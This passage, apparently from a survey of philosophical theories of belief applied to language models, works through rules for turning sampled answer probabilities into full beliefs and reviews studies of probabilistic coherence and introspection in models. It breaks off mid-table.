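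Kumaran treats this as a warning to users who rely on stated confidence as a sign of reliability. It is more encouraging for the study of belief, since on Stalnaker's account a belief is a state that guides action, and standing by an answer is a simple action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* similarly finds that the probabilities models state are relatively good measurements of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models, judged by whether those beliefs help to predict the model's choices in decision problems. The main results of Terranova and colleagues and of Matta and colleagues come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so capability may explain some of the difference. The standard of success also explains some of it, because a model can act consistently on a confident but false opinion.

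## Turning probabilities into full beliefs and spheres

Sampling a model's answers gives probabilities, but doxastic logic describes full, or outright, belief. Turning probabilities into full beliefs requires deciding which of the answers a model sometimes gives count as possibilities it leaves open. Philosophers have proposed several rules for this, but they devised them for rational people with credences. Applying the rules to a language model therefore assumes that the probabilities of its answers are credences, or at least behave like them.

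The simplest rule counts a proposition as believed only if it has probability 1. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb rejects this rule in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* (2012) because people believe many things without being certain of them. The rule suits sampled answers even worse, since a model that answered "Paris" 99 times and "Lyon" once would not count as believing that Paris is the capital of France.

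An invented example shows how less demanding rules work. Suppose someone asks a model many times, at temperature 1, where a little-known composer was born, and the model names four towns:

| Town | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The composer was born in only one town, so the answers form a question partition. Nothing else about the composer matters here, so each town can stand for one world.

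### The Lockean threshold

The Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke, ties belief to high probability. Given a threshold t,

the model believes X exactly when P(X) ≥ t.

The threshold has to be above one half, since otherwise a model could believe both a statement and its negation.

If t is 0.80, the model believes "not D", which has probability 0.90, and "not C", which has probability 0.86. Together these entail "A or B", but its probability is only 0.76, so the model does not believe it. No set of compatible worlds can represent what this model believes. Only worlds A and B fit both beliefs, and "A or B" is true in each, so by Hintikka's clause the model would have to believe it.

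Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows how this gap can lead to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. At a threshold of 0.99, someone would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

The question of the composer's birthplace is a small lottery of the same kind. At a threshold of 0.53, the model would believe "not A", which has probability 0.54, and also "not B", "not C" and "not D", while believing that the composer was born in one of the four towns. The conflict can be much worse for obscure questions. If a model gave dozens of different answers to a question and none of them often, then by the Lockean rule it would disbelieve every answer it gave.

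### Thresholds that give closed beliefs

The Lockean rule sometimes preserves closure. In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when it gives closed beliefs, assuming that every world has positive probability. A "step" in the distribution is a world that is more probable than all the strictly less probable worlds combined, of which there must be at least one. Some threshold between one half and 1 gives closed beliefs that go beyond tautologies if and only if the distribution has a step.

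The example has two steps. B is one, because 0.30 is more than 0.14 + 0.10. C is another, because 0.14 is more than 0.10. A is not a step, because the other three towns add up to 0.54. Each step produces one closed set of beliefs, containing everything that follows from the claim that the composer was born in the step town or in one at least as probable. Going through the thresholds above 0.70 gives this:

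| Threshold | Beliefs, apart from the tautology | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70, up to 0.76 | "A or B", "not C", "not D" | Yes |
| Above 0.76, up to 0.86 | "not C", "not D" | No |
| Above 0.86, up to 0.90 | "not D" | Yes |
| Above 0.90 | None | Yes, trivially |

So a threshold of 0.75 works, 0.80 fails and 0.88 works again. If one threshold were fixed in advance for all questions, the model's beliefs would be closed on some questions and not on others, and the difference would have little to do with how well the model reasons.

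Flaminio and colleagues also show that closure requires a higher probability as more worlds stay open. If an agent's strongest belief leaves n worlds open, its probability must be above n/(n + 1). "A or B" leaves two worlds open, so it needs more than two thirds, and it has 0.76. A belief that left 50 answers open would need more than 0.98. If all the worlds are equally probable, as in the lottery, there is no step, and the only closed Lockean beliefs are tautologies.

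### Keeping the most probable answers

Another way to secure closure is to choose a set of answers first and then let the model believe whatever is true in all of them. Its beliefs are then closed whatever the probabilities are. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, start from the idea that a believer rules out possibilities that are sufficiently less normal than some others. They define how normal a possibility is by how probable its answer is. In *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), they put the rule in this form:

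keep answer a if Σ P(b) < t, where the sum runs over every answer b with P(b) > P(a).

With t = 0.75, no answer is more probable than A, so the sum for A is 0 and A stays. The sum for B is 0.46, so B stays too. The sum for C is 0.46 + 0.30 = 0.76, just over the limit, so C is ruled out, and so is D. The model therefore believes "A or B".

Everything the model believes under this rule has a probability of at least t. Goodman and Salow compare the rule to the way statisticians report the most probable range for an unknown quantity. The rule also closely resembles top-p sampling. If each town were a single token, a program sampling with p = 0.75 would produce only A and B, the two answers the model leaves open under the rule.

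Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly compare each answer with the most probable one instead:

keep answer a if P(a) ≥ t × P(best answer).

With t = 0.5, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.23, which is half of 0.46. A and B pass but C and D do not, so the model again believes "A or B". Here a *lower* t makes the believer more cautious, because it rules out fewer answers.

Lin and Kelly's rule has an advantage when beliefs change, but it can also make someone believe very improbable things. In an example from Goodman and Salow, your deck is 90% likely to be an ordinary 52-card deck and 10% likely to be a trick deck containing only aces of spades. The question is which deck it is and which card you will draw. "Trick deck" has probability 0.10, while each of the 52 answers that pair the ordinary deck with a particular card has probability of about 0.017. At t = 0.2, an answer needs a probability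 of at least 0.02 to survive, so only "trick deck" does, and you believe something that is 90% likely to be false.

With language models, a poor grouping of the answers could have the same effect. Suppose a model dates an event to 1712 in 10% of its answers, without giving a week, and the other 90% are spread evenly over the 52 weeks of 1713. If each week were treated as a separate answer, the model would believe, by Lin and Kelly's rule, that the event happened in 1712. Goodman and Salow's rule with t = 0.75 would leave all 53 answers open. That is less misleading, but the model would still not count as believing that the event happened in 1713, the year it gives in 90% of its answers.

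### Stable sets

Leitgeb argues in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) that a full belief should have a high probability that stays high under new suppositions. He calls a set of worlds X stable at threshold r if P(X | Y) > r for every proposition Y that has positive probability and is compatible with X.

We don't have to check every Y. The supposition that lowers the probability of X most is the one that leaves only its least probable world together with everything outside X. If r is one half, X is therefore stable exactly when

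P(w) > P(everything outside X), for every world w in X.

In the example, {A} is not stable, because A's probability, 0.46, is less than the 0.54 total for B, C and D. {A, B} is stable because even B, at 0.30, is more probable than C and D together, at 0.24. {A, B, C} is stable because even C, at 0.14, is more probable than D, at 0.10. The set of all four is stable because nothing lies outside it. No other non-empty set is stable.

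Stable sets are always nested when every world has positive probability. Suppose X and Y are stable, but X contains a world x that Y lacks and Y contains a world y that X lacks. Since X is stable and y is outside it, x must be more probable than y. By the same reasoning applied to Y, y must be more probable than x. Both cannot be true, so one of the sets contains the other.

This makes {A, B}, {A, B, C} and the full set a system of spheres. The innermost sphere gives the belief "A or B", and the spheres around it give a plausibility ordering in which A and B tie for first, C is next and D is last. Leitgeb describes stable sets as a sphere system and lists the layers as ranks. These ranks give only an order, unlike Spohn's, and they cover only the answers to one question.

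Leitgeb proved that the Lockean thesis and closure can hold together exactly when the strongest belief is a set that is stable at one half and the threshold equals that set's probability. For finite sets of worlds with positive probabilities, this stability condition is the same inequality that Flaminio and colleagues derived, which is why "A or B" and "not D" appeared in the table of thresholds. Leitgeb concludes that the threshold must depend partly on the probabilities.

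*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) distinguishes two versions of Leitgeb's theory, which differ on which stable set can be an agent's strongest belief. The earlier version, the stability rule, requires the smallest stable set, so the model believes "A or B". The later version, which Leitgeb calls the Humean thesis, allows any stable set, so probabilities limit what an agent may believe without fully determining it. A more cautious agent with the same probabilities as the model could believe only "not D".

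The r in this theory means something different from the t in the others. For X to be stable at threshold r, each world in X must be more than r/(1 − r) times as probable as all the worlds outside X combined. At r = 0.75 that factor is 3, so {A, B} would be stable only if B had a probability above 0.72. The only stable set left is the one containing all four towns, so the model believes nothing about where the composer was born, even though "A or B" has a probability above 0.75.

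### Which distributions produce spheres

The number of spheres depends on how steeply a distribution's probabilities fall. Leitgeb works through a historical example about Newtonian mechanics and the motion of the moon, with seven worlds whose probabilities are 0.54, 0.342, 0.058, 0.03994, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.00006. These give six spheres, because each world begins a new sphere except the fourth, which shares one with the third. They share a sphere because the third world's probability, 0.058, is slightly less than the combined probability of the later worlds, 0.06.

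Distributions with a long tail can have no stable set apart from the full set. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this happens on flip n equals the probability that it happens later, so no set of the form "within n flips" is stable. Someone who followed the stability rule could not believe even that the coin will land heads within 100 flips. Goodman and Salow use this case against stability theories, drawing on an argument by Kelly and Lin. Goodman and Salow's own rule, with t = 0.99, gives the sensible belief that the coin will land heads within seven flips. An answer distribution with a tail in which each answer was at least half as probable as the one before would have few spheres or none before the end of the tail.

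At the other extreme, a tiny difference between nearly equal counts can produce a belief. If four towns received 26, 25, 25 and 24 answers out of 100, the three most frequent would form a stable set, because 25 is more than 24. The model would then believe that the composer was not born in the fourth town, because that town came up one time fewer than two of the others. In an exact tie, the stability rule gives no belief. Leitgeb considers this the right result for a fair lottery, where the probabilities are little guide to what to believe. It is harder to defend a rule under which moving one answer from the fourth town to the first creates a belief.

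### How the question changes the belief

All these rules except the Lockean one depend on how the question divides the worlds. Goodman and Salow accept this and hold that the relevant question is usually the one under discussion. In one of their examples, a fair coin will be flipped 100 times. If the question is how many heads there will be, you can believe that there will be no more than 90. If the question is what the exact sequence will be, all the answers are equally probable, so under both their rule and Lin and Kelly's you leave every sequence open and have no belief about the number of heads.

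In the composer example, some rules are more sensitive than others to how the question divides the possible answers. Suppose town A has two districts, and recording the same model's answers in more detail shows that it names each district in 23% of them. The probabilities are now 0.30, 0.23, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.10. Goodman and Salow's rule with t = 0.75 still gives "A or B", and so does Lin and Kelly's with t = 0.5. But B and the two districts of A no longer form a stable set, because each district's probability of 0.23 is less than the combined 0.24 for C and D. The smallest stable set now includes C, which leaves only the belief "not D".

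Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, develops an account on which contradictory beliefs are acceptable if they answer different questions. Like other work on "weak" belief, it treats belief as close to a best guess, so someone can believe a claim whose probability is below one half. In his example, an urn holds 45 blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow marbles. If asked what colour a randomly drawn marble is, someone may believe that it is blue, because blue is the most probable colour. If asked instead whether the marble is blue, the same person may believe that it isn't, because the probability that it isn't blue is 0.55.

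The formal rule selects the shortest list of answers that is more than t times as probable as any rival list of the same length. A list may not skip an answer whose probability falls between those of two answers it includes. With t = 1, the model believes "blue". With t = 1.5, it believes only "blue or green", because 0.45 is not more than 1.5 × 0.30. For the composer's birthplace, the model believes the single answer A at the same t, because A's probability is 0.46, which is 0.01 above the 0.45 it must exceed.

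Weak belief matters for language models because researchers ask them both open and yes-or-no questions. A model might answer "A" when asked where the composer was born, but "no" when asked whether the composer was born in A. On Jovićević's account, these apparently inconsistent answers may be reasonable responses to two different sets of alternatives. If belief requires a probability above one half, no single set of probabilities can justify both answers. The weak account is more charitable to models, but it makes real inconsistency harder to detect. Jovićević leaves open how weak belief relates to full belief.

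### How many samples the rules need

The probabilities so far have been exact, but in practice researchers estimate them from a limited number of answers. When a proposition has probability p, the standard error of its frequency in n independent samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For "A or B", with p = 0.76 and n = 100, that is about 0.043, more than four times the distance between 0.76 and the threshold of 0.75. In about a third of such 100-answer samples, A and B would together get fewer than 75 answers. Goodman and Salow's rule would then keep C as well, and the model would no longer count as believing "A or B".

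The threshold rule needs about 7,300 samples to place 0.76 two standard errors above 0.75. The other rules need fewer because their margins are wider here. {A, B} is stable only if B is more frequent than C and D together. That margin is 0.06, and about 600 samples put it two standard errors above zero. Lin and Kelly's rule needs about 335. These differences come from the chosen numbers and don't show that one rule is generally more reliable. But in a survey of thousands of questions, some probabilities will fall close to any threshold, and the beliefs on those questions will depend on sampling chance.

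When researchers estimate a model's probabilities by sampling its answers, the outer spheres are the hardest to find because they contain the least probable answers. An answer with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples. The least probable world in Leitgeb's seven-world case, at 0.00006, would appear about once in 17,000 samples. A plausibility ordering has to rank such improbable answers, but researchers can't distinguish an answer missing from their samples from one the model would never give. Researchers who can read the model's token probabilities directly avoid this problem for one-token answers.

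### How temperature changes the belief

Taking more samples cannot remove the effect of temperature. If every answer is a single token, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, which takes A from 0.46 to about 0.64. A is then more probable than all the other answers combined, so {A} becomes stable. The table gives the strongest belief under each rule at three temperatures.

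| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B, C, D (rounded) | Lockean, t = 0.80 | Goodman and Salow, t = 0.75 | Lin and Kelly, t = 0.5 | Stability rule, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64, 0.27, 0.06, 0.03 | "A or B" | "A or B" | A | A |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.30, 0.14, 0.10 | None; not closed | "A or B" | "A or B" | "A or B" |
| 2 | 0.35, 0.29, 0.20, 0.17 | None; not closed | "not D" | "not D" | "not D" |

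Raising T from 0.5 to 2 also reduces the number of spheres from four to two. At T = 0.5 there is one for each town, so the ordering separates A from B.

Under Lin and Kelly's rule, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the threshold. The rule depends only on the ratio of an answer's probability to the highest probability, and a temperature of T raises that ratio to the power 1/T. Sampling at T = 0.5 with a threshold of t = 0.5 therefore gives the same beliefs as sampling at T = 1 with t = 0.71. How cautious the believer is depends on both the threshold and the temperature, so a report of one should include the other.

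The best candidate for a privileged setting is the one Keeling and Street recommended, T = 1 with no token filtering. Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration results support this choice more strongly for pre-trained models that answer directly than for fine-tuned ones.

One could instead use the temperature at which people actually run the model. This fits the idea that belief guides action, since the temperature affects what the model does. But the same model would then have different beliefs at different temperatures, so the beliefs would belong to the model together with its settings. Near T = 0, where the program always picks the most probable token, the model would count as certain of every answer it gave. That would be odd, since many people choose this setting only to make the output repeatable.

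A more cautious approach would count only what a model believes across a range of settings. In the table, "not D" passes this test under every rule that guarantees closure. The order of the four answers also stays the same at every temperature, so it is safer to say that the model favours A over B than that it believes A. Changing the temperature is guaranteed to preserve the order only for one-token answers. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token in turn, so the most probable answer at one setting may not be the most probable at another.

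### Credal language models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, avoid choosing a threshold by using several distributions. They train five adapters for one model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the model's behaviour while the model's original parameters stay fixed. All five adapters learn from the same training material, but with different settings and different random selections of examples. Each one assigns its own probability to every answer.

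The lowest of the five is the answer's lower probability, and the highest is its upper probability. The rule is:

keep answer a if its upper probability is at least as high as the highest lower probability of any answer.

If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it presents the remaining answers as a set. Suppose the adapters give A between 0.38 and 0.55, B between 0.20 and 0.41, and C and D never more than 0.19. The highest lower probability is A's 0.38. B's upper probability of 0.41 is above that, so the system keeps B and eliminates C and D. The result is again "A or B", but this time because the ranges of A and B overlap, whatever their total probability.

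When the adapters agree, the rule picks the most probable answer. If all five gave 0.46, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.10, the system would commit to A even though it gives A less than an even chance of being right. The rule guards against disagreement between adapters but sets no minimum probability, so its commitments are closer to Jovićević's weak belief than to Leitgeb's stable belief.

The rule has no threshold or temperature of its own, but the number of adapters and the temperature used to compute their probabilities can still affect which answers it keeps open. Adding adapters can only widen the ranges and so keep more answers open, which is why Manchingal and colleagues compare the sizes of these sets only when the number of adapters is the same. The rule also uses the adapters' probabilities as given, so rescaling them at another temperature could change which ranges overlap.

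For open questions, Manchingal and colleagues apply the rule to meanings as well as words. "Paris" and "The" may both survive as the first word of a reply when both lead to the answer Paris. The system therefore generates complete answers, groups those that every adapter classifies as equivalent, and adds up each adapter's probabilities within a group. It also adds the total probability of the answers it has not generated to each group's upper probability, so an incomplete search makes it less likely to settle on one answer. The system calculates these probabilities directly, so they have no sampling error.

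The tests covered three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73 to 91% of the time and was right in 89 to 98% of those cases. When the questions were about a passage, it committed to an answer on 31 to 48% of them, but on only 4 to 8% when the passage was replaced with a wrong one. This is encouraging for a measure of belief, since a believer who has lost their evidence should often suspend judgment. However, all five adapters share the same underlying model, so an error from its original training can persist in all of them and look like firm belief.

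The system can also commit to an answer that doesn't reflect a belief about the question. With one of the models, it committed on 97% of a set of harmful requests but only 38% of harmless ones. The committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, because safety training had made all five adapters start their replies the same way.

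## Consistency, logical closure and introspection

The beliefs in the composer example all concerned one question. A single set of worlds that represents a model's beliefs more generally has to fit the model's answers to many related questions. Probability theory provides an exact test of whether any such set exists.

### The coherence test

Let *p* again be "Paris is the capital of France" and *q* "the French parliament sits in Paris". Suppose a model's answers give credences of 0.8 in *p*, 0.7 in *q* and 0.3 in "*p* and *q*". Credences are coherent when a single probability distribution over the worlds reproduces them all. This means giving each world a non-negative weight so that the weights add up to 1 and each statement's credence equals the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

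No weights on the worlds can match the model's probabilities here. The worlds where *p* is false must have a total weight of 0.2, and those where *q* is false must have 0.3, so together they have at most 0.5. That leaves at least 0.5 for w1, the only world where both statements are true, but the model gave "*p* and *q*" only 0.3.

Bruno de Finetti put the same test in terms of bets. A trader treats each credence as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The trader sells the model tickets on *p* and *q* for 1.50 in total and buys a ticket on "*p* and *q*" for 0.30, keeping 1.20. In w1 the trader pays out 2 and collects 1. The trader pays out 1 in w2 and w3 and nothing in w4, so the trader gains at least 0.20 in every world. A set of bets that guarantees a gain is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them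 exists.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked. In the example, the guaranteed gain is 0.20 on three tickets, or about 0.067 per unit. This figure is also the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which are about 0.73, 0.63 and 0.37. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the measure applies to a model's responses, which may not correspond to its beliefs. Coherence also does not imply accuracy, since someone certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

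A consistency test has to cover all the answers together. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that checking statements in pairs does not establish that one probability distribution fits them all. If a model gave each of three towns a 0.5 probability of being a composer's only birthplace, any two of the answers would be compatible, but the three probabilities would add up to 1.5, which is more than the maximum of 1.

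### When majorities conflict

Coherent credences can produce full beliefs that contradict each other. Suppose w1, w2 and w3 are equally likely and w4 is impossible. Then *p* has probability 2/3, *q* has 2/3 and "*p* and *q*" has 1/3. These credences are coherent because they come from a single probability distribution. But taking the majority answer to each question has the model affirming *p*, affirming *q* and denying "*p* and *q*". The lottery paradox has the same structure.

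The incoherent credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 produce the same three majority answers. So researchers who record only "yes" or "no" can't tell whether a model has coherent credences but an unsuitable rule for full belief, or has credences that no set of worlds fits.

The philosopher Gregor Betz and the computer scientist Kyle Richardson used conflicting majorities to explain why models contradict themselves. As DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* summarises the idea, a model absorbs the views of many authors in pre-training without any procedure for reviewing them. The combined view can be inconsistent even if each author is consistent. If three authors describe w1, w2 and w3 respectively, the majority view is the contradictory one above. Social choice theorists, who study group decisions, call this a discursive dilemma.

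To test the idea, Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each sentence states only which of two objects comes first in an order of 200, so a possible world is a complete ordering. Majorities on different pairs can easily conflict. If three authors order three objects as *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, two of them put *a* before *b*, two put *b* before *c*, and two put *c* before *a*, so no ordering fits all three majorities.

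After pre-training, the models' credences failed tests of coherence and consistency, even though the training texts were consistent. Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and trained them on those texts. This substantially reduced the inconsistencies but did not eliminate them. The experiments showed that a pure text predictor can become more coherent without a separate logic module, though they used a language far simpler than English.

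Conflicting majorities explain contradictory full beliefs but not incoherent credences, because averaging the credences of coherent authors always gives coherent credences. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, attributes the incoherence to the mixture of authors changing with the prompt. Suppose half the authors assert *p*, half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A perfect text predictor might give *p* a probability of 0.8 after a prompt in one style and 0.2 after a prompt in the other. Both are correct predictions of the text, but a trader who buys a bet on *p* at 0.2 and sells it at 0.8 gains 0.60 whether or not *p* is true. More data would not help, because the predictor is already perfect. This result applies to idealised pre-training, and later training could reduce the effect.

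### Negation and exclusive alternatives

In *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026), Li, He and Li asked ten linked questions about each of 160 items. Each item had exactly three possible labels, which can serve as three worlds. In most items, the labels indicated whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. The tenth question was which label applied.

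Li and colleagues compared Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. For Qwen, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", much like the simpler version of the Minimal Assent Connection. They also had Qwen state probabilities for some questions.

| Requirement | Jev | Qwen, "yes" share | Qwen, stated |
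|---|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 (average error) | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "no" to both "X" and "not X", out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| The three labels add up to 1 (average total) | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev's average total of 1.14 doesn't fit any distribution over three worlds, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Random variation between repeated requests explains only about 0.013 of its error on negation. Jev's errors were concentrated on uncertain cases, while Qwen's "yes" share was as incoherent when the model was confident as when it was uncertain.

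Qwen's two sets of probabilities also erred in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from the method of measurement. This is a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection, though the study tested only one language model, with its reasoning turned off. Passing all the tests would not have shown much either, because a model that gave every label 1/3 and every negated label 2/3 would be perfectly coherent regardless of the items' content.

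Older models had similar trouble with simple rules of probability. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 systematically violated them in ways that resemble people's errors. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of models violating the rule for negation and giving a specific claim a higher probability than a more general one. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that 553 people had answered, along with each person's demographic profile. They found that GPT-5 followed the rule for negation almost perfectly.

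### Conjunction, entailment and hidden causes

GPT-5 still made mistakes with combined statements, sometimes judging "*A* and *B*" more probable than one of its parts or "*A* or *B*" less probable than one of its parts. In possible-worlds terms, either mistake gives a set of worlds less weight than one of its subsets. Some human participants judged a conjunction more probable than *both* its parts, but GPT-5 never did. Imannezhad and colleagues asked the model to answer as particular people, so its errors may come partly from the roles it was playing.

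Matta and colleagues tested entailment with two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" They compared each question with its second step alone, in this example by supplying the director's name. Answering the full question correctly entails answering the second step correctly, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. In the reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, sampled answers violated this requirement on 31% of questions. With only 16 samples per question, chance probably explains some of these violations. Matta and colleagues add that a violation may show either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that sampling frequencies do not match its credences.

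Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested probabilities that depend on a hidden fact. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one source may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Averaging over the two cases gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

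A coherent model's direct estimate should equal the average calculated from its answers to the other questions, even if all its answers are wrong. Potash asked seven recent models each question in a separate conversation. The gap between the direct estimate and the calculated average was, on average, 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and larger for the other five.

Rewording the questions helped to separate unstable answers from incoherent ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps of the same average size. GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers over more wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, which is better evidence that its underlying judgments conflict.

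### Coherence and capability

These results suggest that newer models follow the simplest rules better. GPT-5 handles negation well, and in Potash's tests each of the seven models assigned the possible hidden facts probabilities that nearly always added up to 1. But longer reasoning did not bring greater coherence. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and was less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol, which used about 400.

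Other comparisons show no steady improvement with size or release date. Matta and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and most of their measures of coherence, although larger models were less sensitive to paraphrase. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of share returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, ahead of newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its guaranteed loss was 0.002 per unit staked, compared with 0.199 for the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately.

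Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, had the same effect. Random sampling was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

Differences in confidence complicate comparisons of coherence between models, because a model can easily be coherent when all its probabilities are near 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy found that the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 looked almost perfectly coherent on the main measure, but was also nearly certain of most of its answers. Larger models may therefore look more coherent partly because they are more overconfident.

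### What introspection requires

Axioms 4 and 5 concern an agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. If we treat a language model's sincere statements as expressing its beliefs, axiom 4 requires a model that believes *p* to say so when asked, and axiom 5 requires a model that does not believe *p* to say that it doesn't. Axioms 5 and D together also prevent an agent from falsely believing that it believes *p*. If it does not believe *p*, axiom 5 requires it to believe that it doesn't, and axiom D then prevents it from also believing that it does.

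A direct test would first identify a model's beliefs from its sampled answers, using one of the rules for full belief. Researchers would then ask the model in fresh conversations whether it holds each belief. They would also need to include questions on which it has no belief, because a model that claimed to believe everything would satisfy axiom 4.

The closest evidence compares a model's stated confidence with how often it gives the same answer. Matta and colleagues note that asking a model for its confidence assumes it can introspect accurately, yet their main model reported near-certainty in several incompatible answers. If widely scattered answers mean that the model has no belief, it was reporting beliefs it lacked, which axioms 5 and D together rule out. But the sampled answers might be a poor guide to its beliefs. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model keeps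 its answer, which suggests that such reports carry some information.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a graded version of the requirement, on which "I am certain that *p*" is appropriate only when credence in *p* is very high. This version avoids setting a threshold for full belief, but it still requires an independent measure of credence.

Knowing what one believes is different from knowing how reliable one is. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's misjudgment of its own competence "metacognitive" miscalibration. An agent could satisfy both introspection axioms and still greatly overestimate how many of its beliefs are true.

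### Limiting closure

No language model is likely to satisfy full logical closure. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict definition under which a model believes *p* only if it has high confidence in *p*, believes everything that follows from *p*, and believes nothing that implies *p* is false. The paper also describes a weaker standard that covers only relevant consequences and requires closure only with some probability. For example, a model that believes Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami might also be expected to believe he lives in Miami.

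That conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, since Messi could commute from another city. It depends on background beliefs about where footballers live. The weaker standard is more realistic, but it makes definite predictions only if researchers decide which consequences are relevant before they see the answers.

Dragonevskiy limits the number of statements that must be coherent with one another. Checking the coherence of a large collection can take an impractical amount of computation, but checking small groups is feasible. A model can be coherent on every pair of related statements without being coherent on every group of three. Dragonevskiy predicted that training a model to be coherent on pairs would carry over to new pairs but not to larger groups.

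In an experiment with a small Qwen model, training on pairs reduced its median incoherence on new statements and their negations from 0.237 to 0.0015. The model also became more coherent on groups of three statements it had not been trained on, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". The prediction was therefore partly wrong, but the result shows that this way of limiting closure can be tested.

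### Fragments and impossible worlds

Stalnaker's proposal that one believer can have several belief states fits some of this evidence. Dragonevskiy asked Qwen2.5 models about the same facts in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Their answers were mostly consistent within each format but often inconsistent across formats. The seven-billion-parameter model's answers conflicted mainly on mountain heights and river lengths, while its answers about capitals agreed across formats. A separate belief state for each format would explain the conflict, and it predicts that new answers in the same format will also be consistent with each other.

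The share forecasts are harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS-120B gave incoherent answers when asked the 14 questions in separate conversations, all in the same format, but almost perfectly coherent ones when asked them together. To represent the separate answers, we might need a different belief state for each question, and the proposal would then make no predictions. Asking related questions together does not always help, since Jev was equally incoherent whether its ten questions came separately or together.

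Hintikka's impossible worlds can represent incoherent credences in a single state. In the example with 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, we could add a world where *p* is true and *q* is true but "*p* and *q*" is false. The following weights reproduce all three credences:

- 0.3 on w1, where both statements and their conjunction are true
- 0.2 on the impossible world
- 0.3 on w2, where only *p* is true
- 0.2 on w3, where only *q* is true

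The impossible world needs a weight of at least 0.2, so this weight could measure how incoherent the model is. But if we allow every assignment of true and false as a world, some distribution over those worlds will fit any credences. The repair rules anything out only if it limits the impossible worlds in advance, for instance to those whose contradictions take more than a certain number of steps to find. It would then predict that models avoid simple contradictions, and the 196 pairs in which Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation would count against it.

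### Whether coherence norms apply to models

Another response is to treat coherence and closure as norms for how beliefs ought to be. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such norms bind some language models but not others. A purely pre-trained model's task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions, so requiring coherence would conflict with that task. Such a model is *arational*, meaning that standards of rationality do not apply to it.

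A model fine-tuned for truthfulness is different because its internal states can acquire the function of being true. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so they defeat that purpose. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. It scores credences by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a lower, and therefore better, score in every world. The example shows how this works:

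| World | Score of 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 | Score of 0.73, 0.63, 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
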